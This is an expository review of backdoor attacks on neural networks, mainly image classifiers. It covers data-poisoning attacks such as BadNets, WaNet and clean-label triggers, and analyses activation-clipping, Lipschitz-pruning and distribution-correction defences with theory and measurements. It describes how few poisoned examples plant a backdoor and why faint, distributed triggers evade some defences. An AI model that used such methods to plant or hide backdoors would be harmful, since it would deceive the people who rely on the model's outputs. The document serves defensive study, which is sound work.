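# Bounding internal activations to disable backdoors in trained neural networks

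## How a trigger overrides the evidence, and what "abnormally large" can mean

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when an input carries a particular signal, called the trigger. The network performs about as well as any other on inputs without the trigger, but when the trigger is present it gives the answer the attacker chose, almost regardless of what else the input contains. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. The class that the attacker wants triggered pictures to receive is called the target class.

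Several defences, most of them from 2022 to 2024, rely on the observation that a few internal units in a backdoored network respond unusually strongly when the trigger is present. If the backdoor works through those responses, removing the units or capping their output should disable it without retraining the network or finding out what the trigger looks like. It is not obvious that backdoors do work this way, partly because "unusually strongly" can mean several things.

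The standard example is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which trained a detector of U.S. traffic signs to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it carried a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. They poisoned the training data by pasting the square onto copies of some stop-sign images, changing the labels of those copies to "speed limit", and adding them to the training set. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the poisoned images, so testing it on ordinary images would have revealed little wrong. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

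An attacker can plant a backdoor with very little poisoned data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added 57 doctored photographs to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000. The trained network then identified more than 90% of faces wearing a certain pair of purple sunglasses as the target person.

### From pixels to the wrong label

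A network of this kind is a stack of layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous one produced, multiplies them by weights, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function:

$$a_i = \phi(W_i a_{i-1} + b_i),$$

where $a_0$ is the image itself. The value inside the brackets is a unit's pre-activation, and the value after $\phi$ is its activation. In a convolutional layer the weights form small filters, and the layer applies each filter at every position in the image. The grid of numbers that one filter produces is a channel, which several of the papers call a neuron.

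The usual choice for $\phi$ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its output has no upper limit. A batch normalisation step often comes between the convolution and the ReLU. It replaces each value $z$ in a channel with $\gamma (z-\mu)/\sqrt{v+\epsilon} + \beta$, where $\mu$ and $v$ are the channel's mean and variance recorded during training, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. These values are all fixed after training, so the step is only a multiplication and an addition. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) merges it with the convolution and treats the pair as one linear layer. The network's last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin is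 the difference between the highest logit and the second highest.

A stop sign with the yellow square on it still has most of the pixels of an ordinary stop sign, and they drive the channels that raise the "stop" logit just as they would without the square. The square drives other channels. In the last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present, while the rest behaved as before. (In a smaller network for handwritten digits, they found filters devoted to the trigger as early as the first layer. They found no such early filters in the traffic-sign networks, and suspected that those networks detect the trigger gradually over several layers because it appears at many sizes and angles.) So the evidence for "stop" reaches the late layers mostly intact. The trigger overrides that evidence by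 contributing more to the output, and the network gives the wrong label.

How much does the trigger have to contribute? Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, give a short argument for the simplest case, a linear model. Suppose training has given every training image, clean or poisoned, a margin of at least $\tau$. Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the logits of the true class and the target class, $x$ a clean image and $v$ the trigger added to it. Then

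$$g_s(x) - g_t(x) \ge \tau \quad\text{and}\quad g_t(x+v) - g_s(x+v) \ge \tau.$$

In a linear model the logit of a sum is the sum of the logits, so adding the two inequalities leaves

$$g_t(v) - g_s(v) \ge 2\tau.$$

The trigger has to cancel the true class's lead and then give the target class an equal lead. Wang and colleagues expect the same tendency in real, nonlinear networks. They argue that training overfits to the trigger because it is the same in every poisoned image, while pictures of birds, for example, vary widely. This overfitting raises the target logit and lowers the others. In a toy problem with 500 training points per class, ten poisoned points were enough to send 92% of triggered test points to the target class. With a hundred poisoned points, 99% went to the target class, and its largest possible margin stood out more.

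The inequality constrains only a total, so it does not determine how large any single internal response must be for a trigger to override the evidence. A shift of 10 in the difference between two logits can come from one channel that contributes all 10, or from 500 channels that contribute 0.02 each. An outlier would be visible inside the network only in the first case.

### The triggers that recur

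Six attacks recur in the experiments, and they vary widely in how much of the image they change. *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) uses typical settings. It mainly uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes.

The fixed patch, usually called BadNets after the paper, overwrites a few pixels. Here it is a 3 × 3 block, always in the same place. The blended trigger mixes a pattern $k$ into the image $x$ as $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$. Chen and colleagues used a cartoon covering the whole image, while the CIFAR-10 version blends in only a small patch, with $\alpha = 0.2$.

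The chessboard trigger adds a faint regular pattern to the entire image, at an intensity of 3 on a scale of 255. The review *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) classes it as imperceptible. The pattern can be faint because, according to *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019), an image-wide perturbation needs a smaller overall size to succeed than one confined to a few pixels.

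*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the picture slightly instead of adding a pattern. It shifts a coarse grid of control points and interpolates smoothly between them. Human inspectors misjudged 28% of the images in the paper's test, compared with 2.6 to 7.7% for four earlier kinds of trigger. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) trains a second network to generate a different trigger for every picture. A trigger made for one picture mostly fails on another. With mismatched triggers, the paper's CIFAR-10 classifier still gave the right class 88% of the time.

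Unlike the other attacks, clean-label poisoning puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so a person checking the training data finds no mislabelled images. Adding the trigger alone works poorly. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) found that even at 25% poisoning only one class exceeded a 50% success rate, because a network that can already recognise an image's class gains little from learning the trigger. They therefore distorted the poisoned images just enough to make the class hard to recognise, and the network learned to rely on the trigger instead.

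### The defender, and three ways to keep score

The defender in this literature has received a finished model, such as a download or an old system whose training data nobody kept. They can read the weights and run images through the network, but they have neither the training set nor an unattacked network to compare with. They also don't know what the trigger looks like or whether there is one. Some defences assume the defender has a small set of clean images, for instance 50 per class on CIFAR-10, whose full training set has 5,000 per class. Zheng and colleagues assume the defender has no clean images. Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves can make the most direct measurement, which is to add the trigger to an image and see which channels react, but the defender can't do this without knowing the trigger.

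Researchers judge a repair by three numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images from other classes that it assigns to the target class, or in the notation of Tsipras and colleagues

$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right],$$

where $T$ applies the trigger. The condition matters, because a triggered picture of a bird that the network calls a bird is no success for an attacker whose target is "bird". Recovered accuracy, which some papers call PACC, is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to their true class.

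A low attack success rate is weak evidence of repair. A network that labelled every image "truck" would have an attack success rate of zero if the attacker's target were "bird". Wang and colleagues tested a procedure that compares the original network with a copy whose activations they had capped. If the comparison flags an image as suspicious, the procedure rules out the original network's answer and uses the capped copy's best remaining class. This more or less guarantees that a flagged image with the trigger won't receive the attacker's label, but the new label may also be wrong. Against the chessboard trigger, the procedure cut the attack success rate from 99.3% to 0.45%. Recovered accuracy was only 67.4%, compared with a clean accuracy of 89.1%, so about a third of the triggered images still received a wrong label.

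Capping alone can leave a similar gap between recovered and clean accuracy. In a network that used LeakyReLU, a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative values by 0.1, capping cut a patch attack's success rate to 4.8%, but recovered accuracy was 75.7% and clean accuracy was 87.2%. Clean accuracy is a sensible comparison because a repaired network can't be expected to do better on triggered images than on ordinary ones.

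### Four claims about size

Work on these defences tends to conflate four claims: that triggered inputs produce larger activations than clean ones, that the channels responsible for the backdoor have outlying weights, that those channels' responses to clean and triggered inputs follow different distributions, and that bounding activation magnitudes disables the backdoor. Each claim needs different evidence, and any of the first three can be true of a network where the fourth is false.

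Activations can be abnormally large in the sense that poisoned images produce larger values than clean ones. *UNIT* (2024) compared the two in a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, using 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, and the poisoned images produced much larger values. The comparison covered only neurons already selected as the ones behind the backdoor, so it doesn't describe the whole network. The size of the effect also depends on the trigger. Wang and colleagues plotted the largest activation in each channel and found that the patch trigger increased these values greatly, while the chessboard trigger raised them only slightly above those of clean images. In *MM-BD*, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a badly imbalanced training set may cause similar overfitting without a backdoor and set off false alarms.

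Zheng and colleagues use only the weights to compute an upper bound on how strongly each channel can respond to a change in the image, called the channel Lipschitz bound. Their defence prunes the channels where this bound is exceptionally high. In a ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor, most of the channels that responded most strongly to the trigger had abnormally high bounds. But the bound is set by whichever change to the image would affect the channel most, and the trigger may be a different change. A channel with unremarkable weights can respond strongly if the trigger closely matches its filter, while a channel with large weights may barely respond to it.

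A difference in distribution is the weakest of the four because it requires no extreme values. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) describes the trigger as pushing the activations of different images in a similar direction, which shifts their whole distribution. For example, a channel's activations might range from 0 to 4 on clean images, mostly near 1, but stay close to 3 on every triggered image. The two distributions clearly differ, and checks on pre-activation statistics exploit such differences, but a cap at 4 would leave the triggered activations unchanged.

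Only the statement that the backdoor fails once magnitudes are bounded implies that the backdoor depends on large activations. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023), in *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, argue that ReLU has no upper bound, so large signals can pass through and override the features of the true class. An early experiment by Gu and colleagues is consistent with this argument. They multiplied the incoming weights of their trigger-only neurons by 100 and then retrained the later layers for Swedish traffic signs. Accuracy on triggered images fell to 30.8%, from 61.6% without the amplification, though accuracy on clean images also fell, from 74.9% to 59.4%.

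A backdoor may still work when the trigger produces only ordinary responses, even if stronger responses make it more effective. For example, if a trigger adds 30 to the target logit and 12 would be enough, halving its contribution leaves the prediction unchanged. Testing whether a backdoor depends on large responses requires bounding their magnitudes and measuring how often the attack still succeeds, while checking that the network still works on clean images. An early version of activation clipping took this approach on CIFAR-10. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it reduced the success rate of the patch trigger from 99.4% to 1.5%, but the chessboard trigger still succeeded 81.8% of the time.

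## What theory says about large activations and misclassification

Several papers support their defences with a mathematical argument that links backdoors to large or sensitive internal responses. These arguments mostly constrain the network's total response to the trigger, while the defences act on individual channels. Constraining the total doesn't establish whether a backdoor depends on a few large activations.

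### The sensitivity of a network and of a channel

The Lipschitz constant measures how strongly a function can react to a change in its input. For a function $g$ it is the smallest number $L$ such that

$$\|g(x) - g(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x',$$

where the bars denote ordinary Euclidean length. If $L$ is 5, moving the input by a distance of 1 moves the output by at most 5.

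The definition alone implies a lower bound on how sensitive a backdoored network must be. If every image, clean or triggered, has a margin of at least $\tau$, adding the trigger $v$ changes the difference between the true and target logits by at least $2\tau$. The image moves by $\|v\|$, so the Lipschitz constant of that difference is at least $2\tau/\|v\|$. This holds for any network, linear or not, so a fainter trigger needs a more sensitive network. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the chessboard trigger in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* has a length of only 0.31, while a 3 × 3 colour patch covers 27 values and can have a length of up to 5.2. The constant must therefore be at least $6.5\tau$ for the chessboard, but only $0.38\tau$ for the largest possible patch.

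But this sensitivity is a property of the whole network and doesn't identify any particular channel. Networks without backdoors have it too, since tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can fool them.

To get from the network to a channel, start with a single layer. A linear layer $Wx + b$ turns a difference $x - x'$ into $W(x - x')$, because the constant $b$ cancels. The most that $W$ can stretch any vector is its spectral norm $\sigma(W)$, which equals its largest singular value. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. When one function feeds another, their constants multiply: if the first stretches differences at most threefold and the second at most fourfold, the pair stretches them at most twelvefold. For a network $F$ with $L$ layers this gives

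$$\|F\|_{\text{Lip}} \le \prod_{i=1}^{L} \sigma(W_i),$$

a standard result that *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) sets out for networks of linear and convolutional layers.

Zheng and colleagues apply the same reasoning but stop at one channel. Channel $k$ of layer $l$ uses only one row of that layer's weight matrix, $w_k$, and a single row can stretch a vector by at most its own length. The channel's Lipschitz constant therefore satisfies

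$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\text{Lip}} \le \|w_k\| \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma(W_i).$$

The right-hand side is the channel Lipschitz bound. All channels in a layer share the same product over earlier layers, so ranking them by the bound ranks them by the size of their own weights. The pruning rule based on the bound compares channels this way only within a layer.

A convolutional filter slides across an image, and the matrix for that whole operation is very large, so Zheng and colleagues reshape the filter itself into a small matrix and compute its spectral norm. They present this as an approximation, and it can be too low. For example, a 3 × 3 filter for greyscale images whose nine weights are all 1 has a norm of 3 when reshaped, but it multiplies a uniform image by 9 away from the edges. The defence's estimate is therefore not strictly an upper bound, although it may still rank channels sensibly.

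### Why a high bound need not mean a strong response

The product bound is usually loose because it assumes that each layer receives the input it amplifies most. Suppose the first layer multiplies two values by 10 and 0.1, and the second multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has a spectral norm of 10, so the bound is 100. Together, though, the layers multiply each value by 1, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

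*Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) finds that the product is the worst of the bounds it compares. Multiplying the weight matrices together before taking the norm accounts for this kind of cancellation. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the product is also loose because it holds for any activation function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it doesn't use the fact that ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1.

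The product bound can be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, trained a small classifier on two-dimensional data, where they could estimate the true constant by sampling a million points. The estimate was 144, the steepest slope at any training point was 136, and the product bound was 389. For ResNet-50, a much deeper network trained on the ImageNet photographs, the product bound was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the slope measured on images. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so it isn't a practical alternative to the bound.

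A shared factor of $10^{40}$ cancels when channels are compared within one layer, but the ranking can still be wrong. The first layer of the example above multiplies its two values by 10 and 0.1. If two channels follow it, one with weights $(1, 0)$ has a bound of 10 and a true constant of 10. The other, with weights $(0, 5)$, has a bound of 50 but a true constant of only 0.5, because its large weight applies to the value that the first layer shrank. A defence that pruned the channel with the higher bound would remove the wrong one.

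Even the exact constant describes the worst change to the input, which need not be the trigger. In a linear layer, a channel's response to a trigger $v$ is

$$w_k \cdot v = \|w_k\|\,\|v\| \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the channel's weights and the trigger. For a trigger of length 1, a channel with weights of length 5 and a cosine of 0.1 responds by 0.5. A channel with weights of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 responds by 0.9. The bound leaves out the cosine, which nobody can compute without the trigger.

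Zheng and colleagues therefore define a second quantity, the trigger-activated change, which is the average change in a channel's output when the trigger is added. If a small trigger changes a channel's output a lot, the channel's true constant must be high, but a high constant doesn't imply that the trigger changes the output at all. Whether the two quantities are correlated in real networks has to be measured.

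### The override inequality and the effect of capping

In an appendix to *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, Wang and colleagues carry the $2\tau$ argument for linear models over to nonlinear networks by treating the network as linear over short distances. Let $\phi_s$ and $\phi_t$ be the logits of the true (source) class and the target class, $x_s$ a clean image, and $\delta$ a small trigger added to it. To a first approximation,

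$$\phi_t(x_s+\delta) - \phi_s(x_s+\delta) \approx \big[\phi_t(x_s) - \phi_s(x_s)\big] + \delta^{T}\big[\nabla\phi_t(x_s) - \nabla\phi_s(x_s)\big].$$

The gradient $\nabla\phi$ gives how quickly a logit changes with each pixel, so the last term is the trigger's shift towards the target class. The trigger changes the prediction when this shift exceeds the source class's lead. With margins above $\tau$, the shift must exceed $2\tau$, as in the linear model.

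Their account of why capping activations can break the override starts from the way they choose the caps, which is to keep the network's outputs on clean images nearly unchanged. On source-class images, the source logit and its gradient should therefore stay about the same. The target logit has no such protection there. Capping may lower it, and may also shrink its gradient, because a unit that has reached its cap passes on no further change. Writing $\bar\phi$ for the logits after capping, the target's lead over the source class on the triggered image is at most about

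$$\bar\phi_t(x_s) - \bar\phi_s(x_s) + \|\delta\|\,\|\nabla\bar\phi_t(x_s)\| - \delta^{T}\nabla\bar\phi_s(x_s).$$

If this is negative, the trigger fails. (The published version has a plus sign before the source logit and attributes the shrinking gradient to the source class. Both appear to be misprints, since the argument needs the version given here.)

Wang and colleagues claim only that capping *may* make this quantity negative, and even that is hard to support with a first-order argument. The approximation uses slopes measured at the clean image. If every activation on that image is below its cap, the capped and original networks are identical near the image, so their slopes are the same and the approximation predicts that the trigger will work as well as before. Capping can then help only if some activations reach their caps between $x_s$ and $x_s + \delta$, and a linear approximation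 doesn't capture that change. So the derivation fits best when the caps are low enough to affect clean images of other classes.

It also assumes a small additive trigger. The faint chessboard fits that description better than a patch does, but the chessboard was the trigger that mostly survived the early version of clipping.

### A large sum without a large term

The override inequality constrains only a total, so it doesn't determine whether capping individual activations would undo the override. Suppose the true class's logit is 8 higher than the target's on a clean image, and define a channel's outgoing weight as its effect on the target logit relative to the true one.

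In case A, the trigger works through one channel. The channel's activation never exceeds 2 on clean images, but the trigger raises it from 0 to 20. The outgoing weight is 0.5, so the channel contributes 10 toward the target class, which wins by 2. Capping the activation at 2 reduces the contribution to 1, and the true class wins by 7.

In case B, the trigger raises each of 100 channels from 1 to 1.5. With outgoing weights of 0.2, each channel adds 0.1, so the total is again 10 and the target class again wins by 2. A cap at 2 changes nothing because no activation reaches it. The cap would have to be below 1.4 for the true class to win, and if these channels also reach up to 2 on clean images, a cap that low would clip their normal activations.

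Channels presumably vary by 0.5 from one clean image to the next all the time, but the effects of this variation largely cancel. If the 100 channels each moved up or down by 0.5 independently, the typical net effect on the logits would be $\sqrt{100} \times 0.1 = 1$, far too little to overcome a lead of 8. The trigger moves them all in the direction that favours the target class, so their effects add up to 10. The large total effect needed to override a prediction can therefore come from many small changes as well as from one large one.

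The case for activation clipping is therefore missing a step. *MM-BD* attributes the raised target logit to "abnormally large activations" and bases its caps on the observation that a backdoor produces such activations in a subset of neurons in every layer. That may well be true of many attacks, but it is an empirical premise that the paper's $2\tau$ derivation doesn't establish. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* suggests that some triggers are closer to case B. It reports that a pruning defence did poorly against faint triggers and gives as a possible reason that these triggers affect most neurons only moderately.

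### Errors and shifted distributions

Even in case B, the trigger changes the distribution of activations in each of the 100 channels, which a defender could in principle measure. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* illustrates such a shift with a neuron near the end of a ResNet-18. Adding the trigger to a set of images barely changes the distribution of the neuron's activations in a clean network, but clearly changes it in a network backdoored with that trigger.

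The paper then proves, for a simplified classifier, that closing this gap restores the correct answers. The two classes are equally common, and their inputs follow Gaussian distributions centred on $-\mu$ (the source class) and $+\mu$ (the target class). The trigger moves the centre of the source class to $-\mu + \epsilon$. The network has one hidden layer with batch normalisation, a linear activation function and two outputs. A variable $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 controls how much of the distribution shift remains. At $\alpha = 1$ the network is unmodified, while at $\alpha = 0$ the batch normalisation values have been adjusted so that each hidden node has the same distribution on triggered inputs as on clean source-class inputs.

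According to the theorem, recovered accuracy falls steadily as $\alpha$ rises if the network misclassifies less than half of each class, the attack succeeds more than half the time, and triggered inputs are no more spread out than clean ones.

The proof is easiest to follow when the trigger leaves the spread unchanged, as an additive trigger does. The adjustment then just subtracts the average shift that the trigger caused at each node. The source class's lead over the target class is a weighted sum of Gaussian quantities, so it is Gaussian too, and recovered accuracy is

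$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{M - \alpha P}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $M$ the average lead on clean source-class inputs, $P$ the trigger's total push and $s$ the standard deviation of the lead. Because the attack succeeds more than half the time, $P$ must be larger than $M$. With the earlier figures of 8 and 10 and a standard deviation of 4, recovered accuracy is 31% with the full shift, 77% with half of it and 98% with none.

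The push $P$ is again a sum over all the hidden nodes, and the theorem holds however that sum is divided, whether one node supplies all of it or thousands each supply a little. So the result supports correcting whole distributions, as the paper's method does, but gives no particular reason to look for extreme values.

The paper describes the theorem's conditions as mild, which is fair for the three listed above. The setting is much more restrictive, because real networks have many layers and nonlinear activation functions. The theorem also does not cover every way two distributions can diverge. A trigger that shifted only nodes with no influence on the output could push the distributions arbitrarily far apart without causing any errors.

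### Backdoors and near-linear behaviour

A different line of theory starts from the shape of the region where the backdoor operates. In 2022, Wang, Ding and colleagues, in *Training with More Confidence*, considered triggers that overwrite fixed pixels with fixed values. If inputs had only three coordinates and the trigger set the third to $z_t$, every triggered input would lie on the plane $z = z_t$. They prove that an ideal backdoor, one that always works and that no other trigger can set off, corresponds to exactly one such flat region. (They call it a hyperplane, although a trigger covering several pixels fixes several coordinates and gives a flat region of lower dimension.)

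The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of overwriting pixels, and it puts no condition on the network's internal activations. The link to activations comes from a separate observation. ReLU is linear on positive inputs, so a layer whose pre-activations are all positive acts as a linear function. In a ResNet-18 trained so that only certain neurons carried the backdoor, those neurons' pre-activations moved into the positive range when the trigger was present. This shift did not occur on clean images, or in the same neurons of an unattacked network with or without the trigger. The paper also reports distinctly higher activations on triggered images in two other architectures and in several layers of the ResNet.

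This evidence fits the idea that triggers raise activations, but the proposed mechanism depends on sign, not size. A pre-activation of 0.5 keeps ReLU on its linear piece just as well as one of 20. The training method that Wang, Ding and colleagues build on the theory therefore flags neurons whose values are at or above zero at least 95% of the time, however small those values are. Near-linear behaviour also makes case B easier to achieve, because small contributions from many units then add up with little interference.

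The method failed against large triggers. It held the attack success rate to about 1% for a 3 × 3 patch on CIFAR-10, but the rate was 32% for a 15 × 15 patch and almost 100% for a 20 × 20 one. The paper's explanation is that a trigger covering most of the image is easy to learn.

### Rarer poisoning needs a stronger trigger

The theoretical result most favourable to large activations comes from a paper on a different question, how strong a trigger must be when the attacker can poison only a few examples. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, study a classifier small enough to solve exactly:

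$$f(x) = w^{T}x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u^{T}x)^2 + c.$$

The first term is a linear classifier. The second is a single nonlinear unit that squares the input's component along a direction $u$. The attacker adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ (not the $\alpha$ of the previous theorem) to a fraction $\pi$ of the examples in one class and flips their labels.

Without the nonlinear unit, training shifts the weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered test input moves by $\alpha$ in that direction, so the trigger's effect on the output is proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. To keep this effect constant as poisoning becomes rarer, the trigger's strength $\alpha$ has to grow as $\pi^{-1/2}$.

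When the nonlinear unit is aligned with the trigger, training makes $\beta$ roughly proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. The unit's squared response to the trigger adds another factor of $\alpha^2$, so the push grows as $\pi\alpha^4$, and the required trigger strength grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$ as $\pi$ shrinks. If the attacker poisons a hundredth as many examples, the linear classifier needs a trigger ten times as strong, compared with about 3.2 times for the classifier with the learned unit. To first order in $\pi$, poisoning does not reduce clean accuracy for either classifier.

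In tests of the formulas on data drawn from Gaussian distributions fitted to real image sets, the measured exponents were close to −1/2 and −1/4. On data modelled on handwritten digits, with 1% of the source class poisoned and a trigger strength of 1, the attack success rate was 97% with the unit and 15% without it. Ordinary neural networks that were free to learn new features during training needed a weaker trigger at every level of poisoning than networks that were not.

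In this model, an attacker who poisons fewer examples has to produce a more extreme activation, as in case A. Suppose a classifier has 93% clean accuracy and the attacker wants a 90% success rate. If 1% of the source class is poisoned, the limiting formula for rare poisoning requires the trigger to move inputs by about 6 standard deviations of the ordinary variation within a class. The squared response of the nonlinear unit is then about 36 times its average on clean inputs. If 0.01% is poisoned, the trigger must move inputs by about 19 standard deviations, and the squared response is about 356 times the clean average.

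That conclusion depends heavily on the model having only one nonlinear unit. Because that unit alone has to detect the trigger, its response has to be large. A ResNet-18 has thousands of channels, and training could divide the detection among them. The theory doesn't predict whether training would concentrate the response in a few channels or spread it thinly across many.

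## What measurements inside backdoored networks show

The theory leaves open whether training concentrates the response to a trigger in a few channels or spreads it over many. Researchers who know the trigger can check by running the same image through the network with and without the trigger.

In an early comparison of this kind, *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that some of the 128 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored network became visibly more active when the trigger was added. The paper also reduced each neuron's values to a single number, using several norms. With every norm, the highest number in the layer rose when the trigger was present, and it rose most with the norm that keeps only the largest value. The trigger seems to have produced sharp peaks rather than a general increase.

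### Trigger-activated change

Zheng and colleagues turned the comparison into a number for every channel. If $F_k^{(l)}(x)$ is the output of channel $k$ in layer $l$ for image $x$, and $T$ applies the trigger, then the trigger-activated change over a set of test images $D$ is

$$\text{TAC}_k^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \left\| F_k^{(l)}(x) - F_k^{(l)}(T(x)) \right\|_2 .$$

Each output is a grid of values, so the norm depends on both the size of the grid and how far the values move. If every value moves by 0.1, the norm of the change is 3.2 for a 32 × 32 grid but only 0.4 for a 4 × 4 grid. Comparisons therefore make more sense within a layer than between layers.

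The norm also discards the sign. If a trigger raises a channel by 3 on half of the images and lowers it by 3 on the other half, the channel's trigger-activated change is 3, although the average shift is zero. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) averages the signed difference instead, and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) does the same for language models.

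Zheng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a patch backdoor and plotted trigger-activated change against the channel Lipschitz bound for each layer. In some layers, a few channels had far higher trigger-activated change than the rest, and most of those channels also had abnormally high bounds. This looks like case A, in which one channel accounts for most of the backdoor's effect. Based on these plots, they call the correlation strong.

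For a defender, though, channels with high bounds must also tend to be the ones sensitive to the trigger. If five channels respond to the trigger and all have high bounds, but so do twenty others, then 20 of the 25 channels the defender prunes are harmless. Iwahana and colleagues report that existing ways of finding backdoor neurons, including this one, often agree poorly with trigger-activated change. *BAN* (2024) objects that Zheng and colleagues don't thoroughly discuss how a channel's Lipschitz constant relates to that of the whole network.

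The bound may also be less informative for some attacks. Zheng and colleagues found that clean-label poisoning left the narrowest range of pruning thresholds that removed the backdoor without hurting clean accuracy. They suggest the bounds in that network were not especially high.

Trigger-activated change measures how much the trigger changes a channel, but a channel can change a lot without causing the wrong answer. The next layer may give the channel almost no weight, or its effects on the true class and the target class may cancel.

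### Ten attacks on four datasets

Most of these measurements come from ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) made the broadest check so far in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measuring ten attacks on four image datasets. For each network, they report the highest channel bound in any layer and the highest trigger-activated change in the last convolutional layer. The table gives some of their results for ResNet-18, with 5% of the training data poisoned for the first four attacks. BppAttack slightly reduces the number of colour levels in an image. DFBA uses no poisoned data. Instead, the attacker edits a trained network so that one channel in each layer carries the backdoor.

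| Network | Highest bound, CIFAR-10 | Highest change, CIFAR-10 | Highest bound, CIFAR-100 | Highest change, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 6.09 | – | 4.92 | – |
| Patch | 6.59 | 3.90 | 4.64 | 7.32 |
| Blended | 6.49 | 3.05 | 4.73 | 6.46 |
| WaNet | 6.33 | 10.7 | 6.52 | 20.9 |
| BppAttack | 9.42 | 8.50 | 8.76 | 16.3 |
| DFBA | 17.8 | 413 | 17.7 | 413 |

The highest bound in a network is a poor guide to whether it has a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the patch network's highest bound is only 8% above the clean network's, while retraining the same attack with a different random seed typically changes it by about 17%. On CIFAR-100, the patch and blended networks fall below the clean one. These results don't contradict the scatter plots, because a channel can stand out within its own layer without having the highest bound in the network. But an outlying bound alone doesn't indicate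 an attack.

In DFBA, the attacker puts the backdoor in one channel. Its largest response on CIFAR-10 is between 39 and 135 times that of the four trained backdoors in the table. The size of the response depends on the architecture, and in VGG16, another convolutional network, the same attack produced a change of only 5.67.

More surprisingly, WaNet produced a larger change than the patch, even though people find its warping hard to see. This may be partly because warping alters the whole image, which would change activations in a clean network too. To correct for this, Tajalli and colleagues divide each channel's change by the change that the same trigger causes in a network trained without poisoning. They then multiply the result by the channel's bound and average over the layer. On CIFAR-10, the patch scores 16.2 on this combined measure, compared with 9.30 for WaNet and 3.68 for the blended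 trigger. So a raw change of 10 may come more from how the trigger alters the image than from the backdoor.

The highest change also depended on how much of the training data was poisoned. For the patch, it was larger at 0.3% than at 5% on all four datasets (8.03 versus 3.90 on CIFAR-10). This fits the idea that rarer poisoning goes with more extreme responses, but in the theory that result comes from making the trigger stronger, and here the trigger was the same.

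Across 76 backdoored networks, the rank correlation between the highest bound and the highest change was only 0.05. This comparison is between networks, whereas Zheng and colleagues compared channels inside one network, so both results can be right. Tajalli and colleagues have no figures for vision transformers because both measures are defined for convolutional channels.

Other measurements support the view that trained backdoors leave some channels unusually responsive. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) plotted the change in each of 512 neurons and still found high values under attacks designed to hide in the image or in the network's features. *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2024) averaged the two largest changes in each network and found that this average had a correlation of 0.71 with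 how well detectors could separate poisoned images from clean ones.

### Two-peaked pre-activations

Trigger-activated change compares two versions of the same image. *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, a second 2022 paper by much the same group (Zheng, Tang and colleagues), instead compares whole populations of images. For each image, the group recorded the highest value in a channel's grid before the ReLU, which would cut off the negative part of the distribution.

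They fed 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered CIFAR-10 images into a backdoored ResNet-18. In a typical benign neuron, the two sets of values had almost the same distribution, with a single peak. In a typical backdoor neuron they separated, so that pooling them gave two peaks. If a fraction $\rho$ of the images carry the trigger, their model of the pooled distribution is

$$(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2) + \rho\,\mathcal{N}(\hat\mu, \hat\sigma^2),$$

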